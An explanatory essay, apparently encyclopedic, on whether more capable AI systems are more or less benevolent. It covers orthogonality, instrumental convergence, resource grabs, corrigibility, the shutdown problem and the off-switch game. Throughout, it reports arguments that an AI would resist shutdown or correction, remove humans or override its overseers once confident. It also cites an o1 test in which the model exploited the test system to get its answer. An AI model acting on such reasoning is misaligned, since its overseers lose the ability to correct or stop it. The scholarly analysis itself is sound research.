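# Whether more capable AI systems tend to be more or less benevolent towards humans

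## What it means for capability and benevolence to be correlated

Philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about how the capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system relates to its benevolence towards humans. Some expect a more intelligent system to understand morality better and therefore treat people better. Others expect the opposite in practice, because a stronger system has more use for the energy and matter that people live on, and more ways to get rid of people who might switch it off. Much of the modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom asked what anyone could predict about the motives of a superintelligence, a machine whose reasoning far exceeds that of any human.

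People in this dispute can easily confuse a system's goals, what it does to humans while pursuing them, and its abilities. Any of these can differ without the others differing, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

### Capability, benevolence and goals

Capability is how well a system achieves goals across many environments. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in much the same instrumental sense, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, likewise judges an agent by whether it can achieve its goals in general situations, regardless of its internal workings. None of these definitions requires the goals to be sensible. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would rather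 suffer greatly on a Tuesday than feel the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man could still be an excellent planner.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) gives the example of money as an instrumental goal, since people want it for what it buys.

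Benevolence means valuing human survival and welfare for their own sake, so it depends on a system's final goals, and helpful conduct doesn't establish it. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The machine cooperates with people while doing so yields more decimals, but once it expects more decimals from destroying them, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Its final goal never changes, so it was not benevolent even while it cooperated.

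Knowing what people value doesn't show that a system is benevolent either, though most of us seem to assume that benevolence comes with intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. In the later studies, participants were told to understand "intelligence" strictly as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards. They then answered separate questions about the agent's moral competence (whether it knows our norms and foresees harm) and moral motivation (whether it cares about avoiding harm, helping and being fair). Participants expected the more intelligent agent to have more of both. When they read about an agent whose intelligence suddenly rose, they raised their estimate of its moral motivation more for an AI than for a human. These results are evidence about people's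 intuitions, not about machines, but they show how readily people new to the subject assume that a capable system is also a good one.

A system at the opposite end of the scale from benevolence disvalues human survival, meaning that it ranks outcomes in which humans survive below otherwise similar ones in which they don't. It may do this for its own sake, as a machine that hated people would, or instrumentally, because people stand in the way of another goal. Very little of the literature is about hatred. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose view is one of the bleakest in the field, write in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "the issue is not malice, but indifference".

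Two traits correlate in a population when knowing one helps predict the other. The same two traits can correlate in one population and not in another. Capability might not predict benevolence across all physically possible minds, yet still predict it well among the systems that a few companies build in a given decade.

### Possible, equally likely, or independent

Bostrom's paper defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent it is. His stock example is a superhumanly competent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means help with "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's candidates include an agent preserving itself, protecting its current goals from change, reasoning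 better, improving its technology and acquiring more resources.

Both theses come with qualifications. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong writes that the thesis "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are so complicated that describing them would take five planets' worth of material. These exceptions do little to weaken the main idea, but they suggest that benevolence requires some minimum level of capability, since human welfare is too complicated for a system as simple as a thermostat to care about.

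People take "orthogonality" in at least three ways:

- **Possibility.** Almost any pairing of capability and final goal could exist.
- **Equal likelihood.** At any level of capability, each final goal is about as probable as any other.
- **Independence.** Among the systems that people actually build, capability does not predict final goals.

The claim that all goals are equally likely is much stronger than the claim that capability and benevolence are independent. If nine in ten systems were benevolent at every level of capability, the two would be independent, yet benevolence would be much more common than a goal like making paperclips. If all goals were equally likely, almost no system would be benevolent at any level of capability, because goals that include human welfare are a tiny fraction of the goals one could write down.

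In a footnote, Bostrom limits his thesis to what is logically possible and adds that it implies nothing about how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He also at least implicitly rejects the idea that all goals are equally likely, since he thinks a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. However, some of his wording could be read as making a stronger claim. He describes intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, and elsewhere says that his thesis implies "the independence of intelligence and final goals". But variables plotted on perpendicular axes can still be correlated, as height and weight are.

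Later writers have followed the wording of the orthogonality thesis more than the argument for it. Armstrong's abstract says that goals and intelligence levels "are independent of each other", but his paper defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal "can exist". The EA Forum's *Orthogonality thesis* entry uses "not mutually interdependent" in one sentence and "in principle" in the next. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) states the thesis as the claim that intelligence and final goals are "largely independent". Myers and Everett, who are more careful than most, deny that the thesis is a claim about statistical independence and accept that it is compatible with a positive correlation in practice. But a page later they conclude that knowing how intelligent an AI is should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals, which again treats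 the two as independent.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article by Yudkowsky and others, is the fullest statement of the thesis. It distinguishes a weak form, that some possible agent makes paperclips, from a strong form, that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in any way. The strong form concerns only the difficulty of the thinking involved. If humans could work out how to make many paperclips when aliens paid them to, then an agent that simply wanted paperclips could work it out just as well. Readers could easily mistake this for a claim about how often such agents will turn up, even though the article also says that orthogonality tells us nothing about whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip-maker or a nice AI.

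The article argues that if a million bits specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and so 2^1,000,000 chances for a claim of the form "some mind has this property" to be true. This is a good argument that such a mind is possible, but it doesn't show how common such minds are, and the article concedes that one could argue the same way for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Forecasting what AI systems will be like also requires premises about how people make them. Yudkowsky and Soares supply one. After stating that a superintelligence could "in principle" pursue any goal, they claim that "in practice" current methods can produce an enormously wide variety of goals that researchers struggle to predict or shape. This is an empirical claim about training, and the orthogonality thesis provides no evidence for it.

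*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more cautious formulation, in which there is "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals. On this view, training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare, but its intelligence alone does not imply that it will be hostile either.

### The argument from capability to hostility

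What might justify the inference to hostility is a longer argument, whose parts come from several authors:

1. The final goals of an AI system may be indifferent to whether humans survive.
2. Humans use resources that would serve those goals, and human bodies consist of such resources.
3. Humans can interfere, by shutting the system down, altering its goals or building a rival to it.
4. The more capable an agent is, the more it gains from acting on the facts in premises 2 and 3.
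5. So, among agents with indifferent final goals, capability predicts instrumental disvaluing of human survival.

Premise 1 requires only the possibility reading of orthogonality, which even people who doubt the danger tend to accept. For example, the economist Bryan Caplan posted an exchange with Yudkowsky on his blog in which he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016). But "indifferent" has to mean completely indifferent. In *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares explains why a machine that cared nothing for people would kill them, but he acknowledges that its complete indifference is a separate premise, which he does not argue for there. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that sparing humanity would take so little of a powerful AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would determine whether it did so.

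Premises 2 and 3 appear together in a footnote of Bostrom's: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." In the list of premises Caplan was replying to, Yudkowsky says that a paperclip-making machine could kill people without hating them, because their atoms would serve as raw material. Sparing anyone would therefore mean making fewer paperclips. The rival in premise 3 comes from Soares, who points out that if humans have built one superintelligence, they could build another.

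Capability enters the argument at premise 4, in several ways. Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. He also argues that a resource's value depends on the technology available to exploit it, so an agent with mature technology could use almost any matter or energy to pursue almost any goal. A plan against people is also worth more to an agent that can carry it out. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the general point that the problem-solving abilities that make an AI useful can also make it harmful.

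The premise covers more than the power to do harm, because greater capability can change what an agent prefers. A weak paperclip-maker that depends on human miners and factories values human survival instrumentally, because it gets more paperclips in a world with people. If the same machine could run the mines itself, it might prefer a world without people, even though its final goal hadn't changed. But a very capable agent also has less to fear from people and can find resources in more places. Greater capability could therefore reduce what it gains from harming them, so premise 4 is much less obvious than the two before it. Some researchers have tried to use theorems to settle whether most goals favour gaining power.

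This argument adds to the orthogonality thesis without contradicting it, because the thesis is about final goals and the argument's conclusion is about instrumental ones. Even if agents at every level of capability had the same mix of final goals, the capable ones might still be the ones that act against people. The argument also goes beyond what the philosophers Müller and Cannon call the standard argument for existential risk from AI. The two premises of that argument are that AI may reach a level at which humans lose control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Neither premise implies that harmful conduct becomes more likely as capability rises.

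### A population of 1,000 agents

Two groups of agents can be equally benevolent and still differ greatly in how often they harm people. Suppose there are 500 weak agents and 500 strong ones, and that 10% of each group is benevolent. Benevolent agents never harm people. Weak agents never do either, because they have nothing to gain from trying. Of the 450 strong agents that are not benevolent, 360 (80%) harm people.

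The phi coefficient measures how closely two yes-or-no traits go together. It is 0 when one trait gives no information about the other, 1 when they always coincide and −1 when each always excludes the other and one of them is always present. For capability and harm, let *a* be the number of strong agents that do harm, *b* the strong ones that don't, *c* the weak ones that do and *d* the weak ones that don't. Then

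$$\varphi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

With *a* = 360, *b* = 140, *c* = 0 and *d* = 500, the numerator is 180,000 and the denominator is 240,000, so phi for capability and harm is 0.75. For capability and benevolence, phi is zero because the two groups contain the same number of benevolent agents. Capability therefore strongly predicts harm in this population, even though final goals are independent of capability.

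Now suppose developers become better at instilling good values, so that 60% of the strong agents are benevolent, and everything else stays the same. Of the 500 strong agents, 300 are now benevolent, and 160 of the other 200 do harm.

| | Weak agents (of 500) | Strong agents (of 500) | Phi with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population: benevolent | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| First population: harmful | 0 | 360 | +0.75 |
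| Second population: benevolent | 50 | 300 | +0.52 |
| Second population: harmful | 0 | 160 | +0.44 |

In the second population, the strong agents have more benevolent values on average than the weak ones, but they also do all the damage. Capability is therefore positively correlated with both benevolent values and harm, and which correlation we find depends on whether we survey the agents' values or count their victims. Even if 99% of the strong agents were benevolent, four harmful ones would remain, and phi for harm would still be slightly positive, at about 0.06. Phi is calculated from the number of harmful agents, not from how much damage each one does, and four very capable agents might do a great deal.

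These numbers are made up, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that weak agents never harm anyone. Under that assumption, any harm by strong agents produces a positive correlation between capability and harm. But real weak systems make harmful mistakes. If 160 of the 500 weak agents in the second population hurt people through incompetence, capability and harm would not correlate at all, even though only the strong agents would be causing harm deliberately.

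### The possible answers

Several people think that capability and benevolence are positively correlated. Dung reports an argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Aaronson takes this as a sign that intellectual ability helps people reach moral insight. Dung himself defends orthogonality, arguing that a system that wants only some goal G usually has no reason, judged by G, to give G up for something more moral. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a positive correlation in superintelligences that descend from large language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots. It grants that orthogonality is logically possible but calls it "almost certainly wrong as a prediction" about these superintelligences,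 because they would carry human values in their structure.

Intelligence could constrain a machine's goals without making it benevolent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values because an evolved organism learns whatever it needs to survive and flourish. On its own, this argument gives as much reason to expect a machine that values its own survival as one that values ours. Christiano, commenting on the Arbital article, thought that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news. Systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their influence might have a basic advantage, in which case the most capable systems would tend to have worse final goals.

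People who take the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are independent expect no correlation between capability and benevolence. Armstrong comes close to this view when he goes through famous scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and finds a hint that high intelligence has little influence on ethics. But he claims to have shown less, and writes that for people who design AI, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

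Yudkowsky and Soares give the negative answer, but about how an AI would behave. They expect a superintelligence built with current methods to remove humanity's ability to interfere and to take the resources it wants. They expect it to care about thousands of strange things that have nothing to do with us. Bostrom is more guarded, concluding that we "cannot blithely assume" that a machine with an alien goal would leave human interests alone.

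Others hold that whether the correlation is positive or negative depends on how people make the systems. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that, among AI systems now in use, the more capable ones agree better with human moral intuitions, and they attribute this largely to expensive safety training. Capable models that never had that training, or had it removed by further training, do not show the same agreement. Yudkowsky and his co-authors make a related claim, which they call "implementation dependence", that the methods within human reach are varied enough to produce both AI systems that share our values and ones that do not.

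## Competition for resources

An AI system could harm people without having any goal that concerns them, by using up what they need to live. Many later writers start from the reasoning in AI researcher Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

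### Why a chess robot would steal

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, illustrates the drives with a robot that only wants to play chess. If the robot can foresee the effects of its actions, it has a reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm will help it in every later game. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a future version that preferred checkers would play less chess, and to get rid of inconsistent preferences, which waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. The robot will resist anyone who tries to unplug it, since it can't play chess while it's off. It will also want more space, time, free energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal, and nothing in its own goal gives it a reason to care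 who gets hurt when it takes them. Omohundro compares the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro is describing a system that can plan in the wider world and whose goal is to play chess. Existing chess programs play far better than any human, but they lack this ability to plan in the wider world. They can't steal anything because they can only make chess moves.

Capability doesn't determine whether a system is indifferent to people, or whether its goal is insatiable, meaning that more resources would always help achieve it. Capability matters most when the system has to turn what people live on into something it can use, and Bostrom's point about technology applies here. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares this to how we treat cows. He says one big reason people haven't taken cows apart for spare parts is that nobody can yet reassemble the parts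 into something more useful than a cow. If laboratory-grown meat succeeds, the cow population might collapse, much as the horse population fell after the car was invented.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky helped to found. Their agent acts in a universe of *n* separate regions, and its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each one:

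$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

The agent is indifferent to region *i* if $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there. Suppose people live in such a region and the agent could carry out a "cheap lunch" there, the paper's term for a series of actions that may need resources at the start but gives them all back, plus extra. Building solar panels is an example. The agent loses nothing it values by disrupting the region, and it gets its resources back, so a cheap lunch that uses only spare resources never leaves it worse off. If its best plan for the other regions needs the extra resources, it ends up better off.

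The mathematics is simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is more useful for showing that the agent will leave people alone only if it values the state of their region for its own sake, and a worked example suggests that even this may not be enough. An agent without such values will cooperate with people only while it gains more from cooperating than from taking what they have.

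The argument that AI systems would take resources from humans depends largely on the assumption that they would gain more resources than they used in doing so. A weak system usually wouldn't, because people would fight back and fighting them would use more resources than it gained. As a system becomes more capable, it can take resources from more of the world at a net gain.

### Variables missing from the objective

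In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) reaches a similar conclusion by considering optimisation in general. He claims that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the rest to extreme values, which could be very bad if we care about one of those. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

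Variables left out of an AI's objective go to extremes because they compete with the included ones for limited resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. The person always prefers more of every attribute, but more of one eventually means less of another, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. They prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, so the optimisation would not yet have converged.

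Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The best possible outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose no quantity can fall below zero and the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The system will end up with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1.

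In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plot of this example, total value rises, levels off and then falls. A weak optimiser that doesn't get far might therefore leave people better off, while a stronger one with the same objective goes past the peak and makes the outcome worse.

They also prove that the outcome can become arbitrarily bad under two conditions. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that floors might not be that low. In his example, happiness *x* and beauty *y* are equally valuable, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y from exceeding 20. An optimiser that considers only happiness ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is worse than starting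 with 3 of each, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. Neth also points out that the first condition excludes any scale of value with a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a different condition, which is easier to apply to human survival. Some unmentioned attribute must currently be above its minimum, and every possible world in which it is at its minimum must be worse than the present one. If the attribute is the number of living humans, its minimum is zero, and most people would agree that no gain in anything else could make up for human extinction. An optimiser that ignores this number would then eventually leave us worse off than we are now. However, the result holds only in the long run, with no limit on how long that might take. Neth also notes that it's controversial whether we can model AI systems as utility maximisers.

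Some people doubt that optimisers typically go to extremes. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that Russell's claim is probably true of a system that maximises or minimises something, but less clearly true of one that only needs to bring a variable to some plausible value. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. This objection weakens as capability rises, because a more capable system usually knows its environment better.

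Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, expects fixed objectives to become less and less workable because they are so difficult to specify completely and correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could keep everything the objective leaves out at current levels, or people could keep updating the objective as the world changes. The first is hard when nobody can list everything that matters. The second works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and lets them change its objective, and a very capable system might do neither.

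### How much an agent would gain from Earth's sunlight

These arguments imply that an indifferent agent would have some incentive to take what people need, but they don't establish how large that incentive is. The usual test case is sunlight. An agent that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and Earth would freeze unless the agent left a gap. *On eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. A computer's maximum possible speed and memory increase with its energy, most of which is mass, so a system that wanted computing power could use nearly all of the Sun.

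Leaving a gap for Earth would cost very little. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere whose radius is the distance from the Sun to Earth, *d*. Earth blocks a disc of that sphere with Earth's own radius, *r*. With both distances in metres, Earth's share of the Sun's output is

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{r}{2d}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{6.37\times10^{6}}{3.00\times10^{11}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

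or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky uses this figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay he first posted on Twitter. He adds that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough to keep everyone's body going. That's about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output, although it leaves out the energy lost in growing food.

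Whether such a small cost would save us depends on the agent's goal. Suppose its utility is

$$U = R + wH$$

where *R* is the energy it controls, measured in Suns, *H* is 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't, and *w* is the weight it gives to human survival. Leaving the gap reduces *R* by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and adds *w*. The agent therefore leaves the gap if *w* is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which means that it only has to value the survival of humanity as much as half a billionth of a Sun. If *w* is exactly zero, the agent closes the gap, however little it gains. If *w* is negative, it would prefer us dead even if sparing us cost nothing.

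This agent doesn't become more generous as it gains resources. If it controlled a thousand stars, it would still give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a Sun by leaving the gap, and it would still weigh that loss against the same *w*. An agent with diminishing returns, such as one with utility ln *R* + *wH*, would lose a thousandth as much utility from the gap if it controlled a thousand stars instead of one. Greater capability weakens that kind of agent's incentive to harm us because it brings more resources from elsewhere, but the agent would still close the gap if *w* were zero.

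### Caring slightly and not caring at all

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an agent whose *w* is zero can take resources from both the asteroids and Earth, provided that the living world yields more energy than collecting it uses. He is responding to people who expect an AI to leave Earth alone because there's so much more to mine in space. Extra energy early on would also help the AI's probes reach galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

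Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should have put numbers on this. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, a range that includes the sunlight figure. He thought keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year", or by only hours or days if views like those of Soares and Yudkowsky were right, which he finds implausible. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, including helping aliens and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He sees many ways an AI could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it.

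Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. But he thought an AI was less likely to kill humans for resources out of pure indifference than for other reasons. It might have a plan for Earth in particular, be too impatient to wait, or not like humans. A weak AI might kill or threaten people to win. He thought the most likely cause was a war between powerful AI systems, in which one that delayed by a few days could lose much of what it might have had.

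A very powerful AI with no rivals could easily leave humans enough resources to survive, while a weaker one, or one fighting its equals, might not be able to. If Christiano is right, the most dangerous system may be one strong enough to attempt a takeover but not strong enough to win easily.

Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. He agreed that an AI might well care a little about something like humans, but doubted that this would save us. A powerful AI might replace us with a version that suited it better, which he would count as killing us. People who want to preserve nature might likewise change it deeply, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. Another commenter said that a goal involving "something about humans" might favour keeping us alive and well when the system is not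 very intelligent, but stop doing so when it is. A weak system that likes having something human-like around may have nothing better than actual humans, but a much stronger one could build a substitute.

The MIRI essay replies to people who think the size of the solar system is enough to protect us. Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich. He can afford to, so whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. If he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could buy fewer than three billion things, and there are many more possible things than that. This is a good answer to the hope that an AI's preferences will favour us by luck, but a weaker one to Christiano, who thinks an AI has particular reasons to form preferences about the people who made it.

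Yudkowsky also explains why he expects some AI to want all the sunlight. If an AI left to live on the power from one small solar panel, he argues, the company that made it would call it a failure and build another. He thinks that training AI systems on harder problems also makes them more tenacious. His example is a security test of o1, OpenAI's latest model when he wrote the essay. The program that o1 had to break into had failed to start, so the model exploited a flaw in the test system to launch a new copy of the program, which gave it the answer. If an AI's values have a hundred parts, he expects that at least one of them will always benefit from a little more energy.

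The o1 episode is evidence that a model can be very persistent at an assigned task, but it is little evidence about whether a model would have an insatiable goal. The claim about a hundred parts is more plausible, but an AI with that many values could also easily have one that concerns people.

Christiano, Soares and Yudkowsky mostly agree that sparing us would take few of an AI's resources. They mainly disagree about whether a very capable AI would care about us slightly or not at all. Soares thinks that making such an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. Christiano says he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology on which we could be confident that an AI wouldn't care. It does seem a lot to assume that systems that learn from human writing would not care about us at all. But slight care would help us only if it were directed at the people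 who already exist, and Christiano doesn't show that it would be. One commenter suggests that an AI trained on human culture could learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, so that it would leave existing humans alone even if it had no wish to create any.

### Losing resources, losing power and dying

The claim that AI will "take everything" can refer to quite different outcomes. Humanity could keep Earth but lose nearly all the other resources of the universe, live comfortably but lose the power to decide its own future, or die out entirely. If an AI has an insatiable goal and nobody can stop it, we should expect it to take most of what lies beyond Earth. Whether it also kills us depends on how the small weight it may give to our survival compares with the few resources it would give up by sparing us, as discussed above, or on whether people pose a threat to it.

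Soares cares most about humanity losing the wider universe. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said he wasn't claiming with high confidence that humans would be denied a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die. The commenter argued that if AI isn't almost certain to kill everyone, saying that it is resembles a climate activist claiming that one missed emissions target will soon kill all of humanity. Soares denied misleading anyone. He thought AI was unlikely to merely confine humanity to the solar system with primitive technology, and every plausible future he could see involved something he would call death.

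A different commenter estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over. The commenter later lowered this to about 20%, with about a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. These are rough personal guesses, and no new experiment prompted the revision. The commenter still thought it would be "totally insane" to rely on an AI sparing us.

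## Human control as a reason to remove humans

An AI might have a reason to remove people even if it would lose little by leaving them their sunlight. People can switch it off, change its goals or build a competitor, and any of these makes it less likely to achieve its present goal.

The strength of this motive depends on how likely people are to interfere and how much the system would lose if they did. Suppose a system values success at 100 and failure at 0, and expects a 30% chance that people will stop it. That risk lowers the value it can expect by 30, so it would gain from any way of removing the threat that lost it less than 30. But killing people is only one way to remove the threat, and the system would choose it only if it lost less that way than by the alternatives, counting the loss of whatever people were doing for it.

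Soares thinks people could build a rival to a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence would probably find it easier to kill us than to make everything it owns able to withstand whatever we build next. If so, people could be dangerous even to an AI they couldn't harm directly. However, Soares doesn't compare killing people with merely stopping them from building a rival, which might be easier still.

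### Why most goals favour resisting correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system lets them alter it or switch it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and makes sure any systems it builds are corrigible too. Most goals give an agent reasons to resist correction, as with Omohundro's chess robot. A more capable agent may better understand what its programmers meant it to want, but it would still resist being changed.

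It's easy to make a simple program stop when someone presses a button. In a 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues argue that shutdown becomes a problem only when an agent is intelligent and autonomous enough to consider preventing it. The paper is purely theoretical, but researchers have since run shutdown experiments on real models.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button makes it indifferent to the button only if the reward matches the value it expects from carrying on. Suppose it expects 100 units of utility from carrying on. If shutting down is worth only 20, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 150, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives, but only until the value of carrying on changed.

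Armstrong proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the agent's reward so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues analysed a version of this and found that the agent wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure that machines it built would shut down when the button was pressed. They also found that it would plan as if nobody would ever press the button, which can lead to strange behaviour. In their example, an agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5. If the agent arranges for the button to be pressed on tails, it will plan as if the coin will land heads. It therefore values this arrangement at 10, even though the arrangement doesn't make heads more likely.

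Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their requirements. *The shutdown problem* (2024) later presented three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to control whether the shutdown button is pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. An agent could resist correction without harming anyone, so these results support only part of the argument that AI systems would remove humans.

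### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues doubted that making an agent uncertain about its goal would make it corrigible. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues were more optimistic. Their paper *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that wants whatever is best for a particular human but isn't sure what that is.

The robot is considering an act that would be worth *U* to the human. She knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It can act immediately, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or defer by proposing the act and waiting. If it defers, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Its gain from deferring, compared with the better of its other two options, is

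$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where π(*U*) is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the act is worth *U*, and 𝔼 means the average over the robot's beliefs.

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Deferring to a human who always approves the act when it's good and blocks it when it's bad yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot's next best option is to switch itself off, which yields 0, so Δ is 6.

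Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. For example, suppose a good act is worth 10, a bad act is worth −20, and not acting is worth 0. Even a robot that is 99% sure the act is good expects 9.7 from acting immediately and 9.9 from deferring.

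Real people make mistakes, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for a human who chooses wrongly with some probability. If she errs 5% of the time, whether the robot's action is good or bad, the confident robot expects only 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20 ≈ 9.4 from deferring, so it does better by acting without her.

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Acting immediately | Deferring to a human who never errs | Deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time |
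|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Her mistaken vetoes now lose more value than her correct ones preserve. She wrongly blocks a good act 4.95% of the time, which loses 0.495 on average, and rightly blocks a bad one 0.95% of the time, which preserves 0.19. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the robot in Wängberg and colleagues' model never learns the human's preferences. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, because a robot that defers does what she decides.

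With these payoffs and a 5% error rate, the robot stops deferring once it is more than about 97.4% sure that the act is good. If the human erred only 1% of the time, the robot would keep deferring until it was about 99.5% sure. An AI that helped people make better decisions would therefore have more reason to defer to them, although its own confidence would probably also rise with its capability.

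The robot in this game is designed to be benevolent, so when it stops deferring to the human, it does so for the human's own good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. A capable AI may therefore override us without being hostile or mistaken, but if it is wrong about what is good for us, we may be unable to correct it.

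Designers could make the robot defer more by making it less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this would also make the robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more options to choose from.

### Objections to relying on uncertainty

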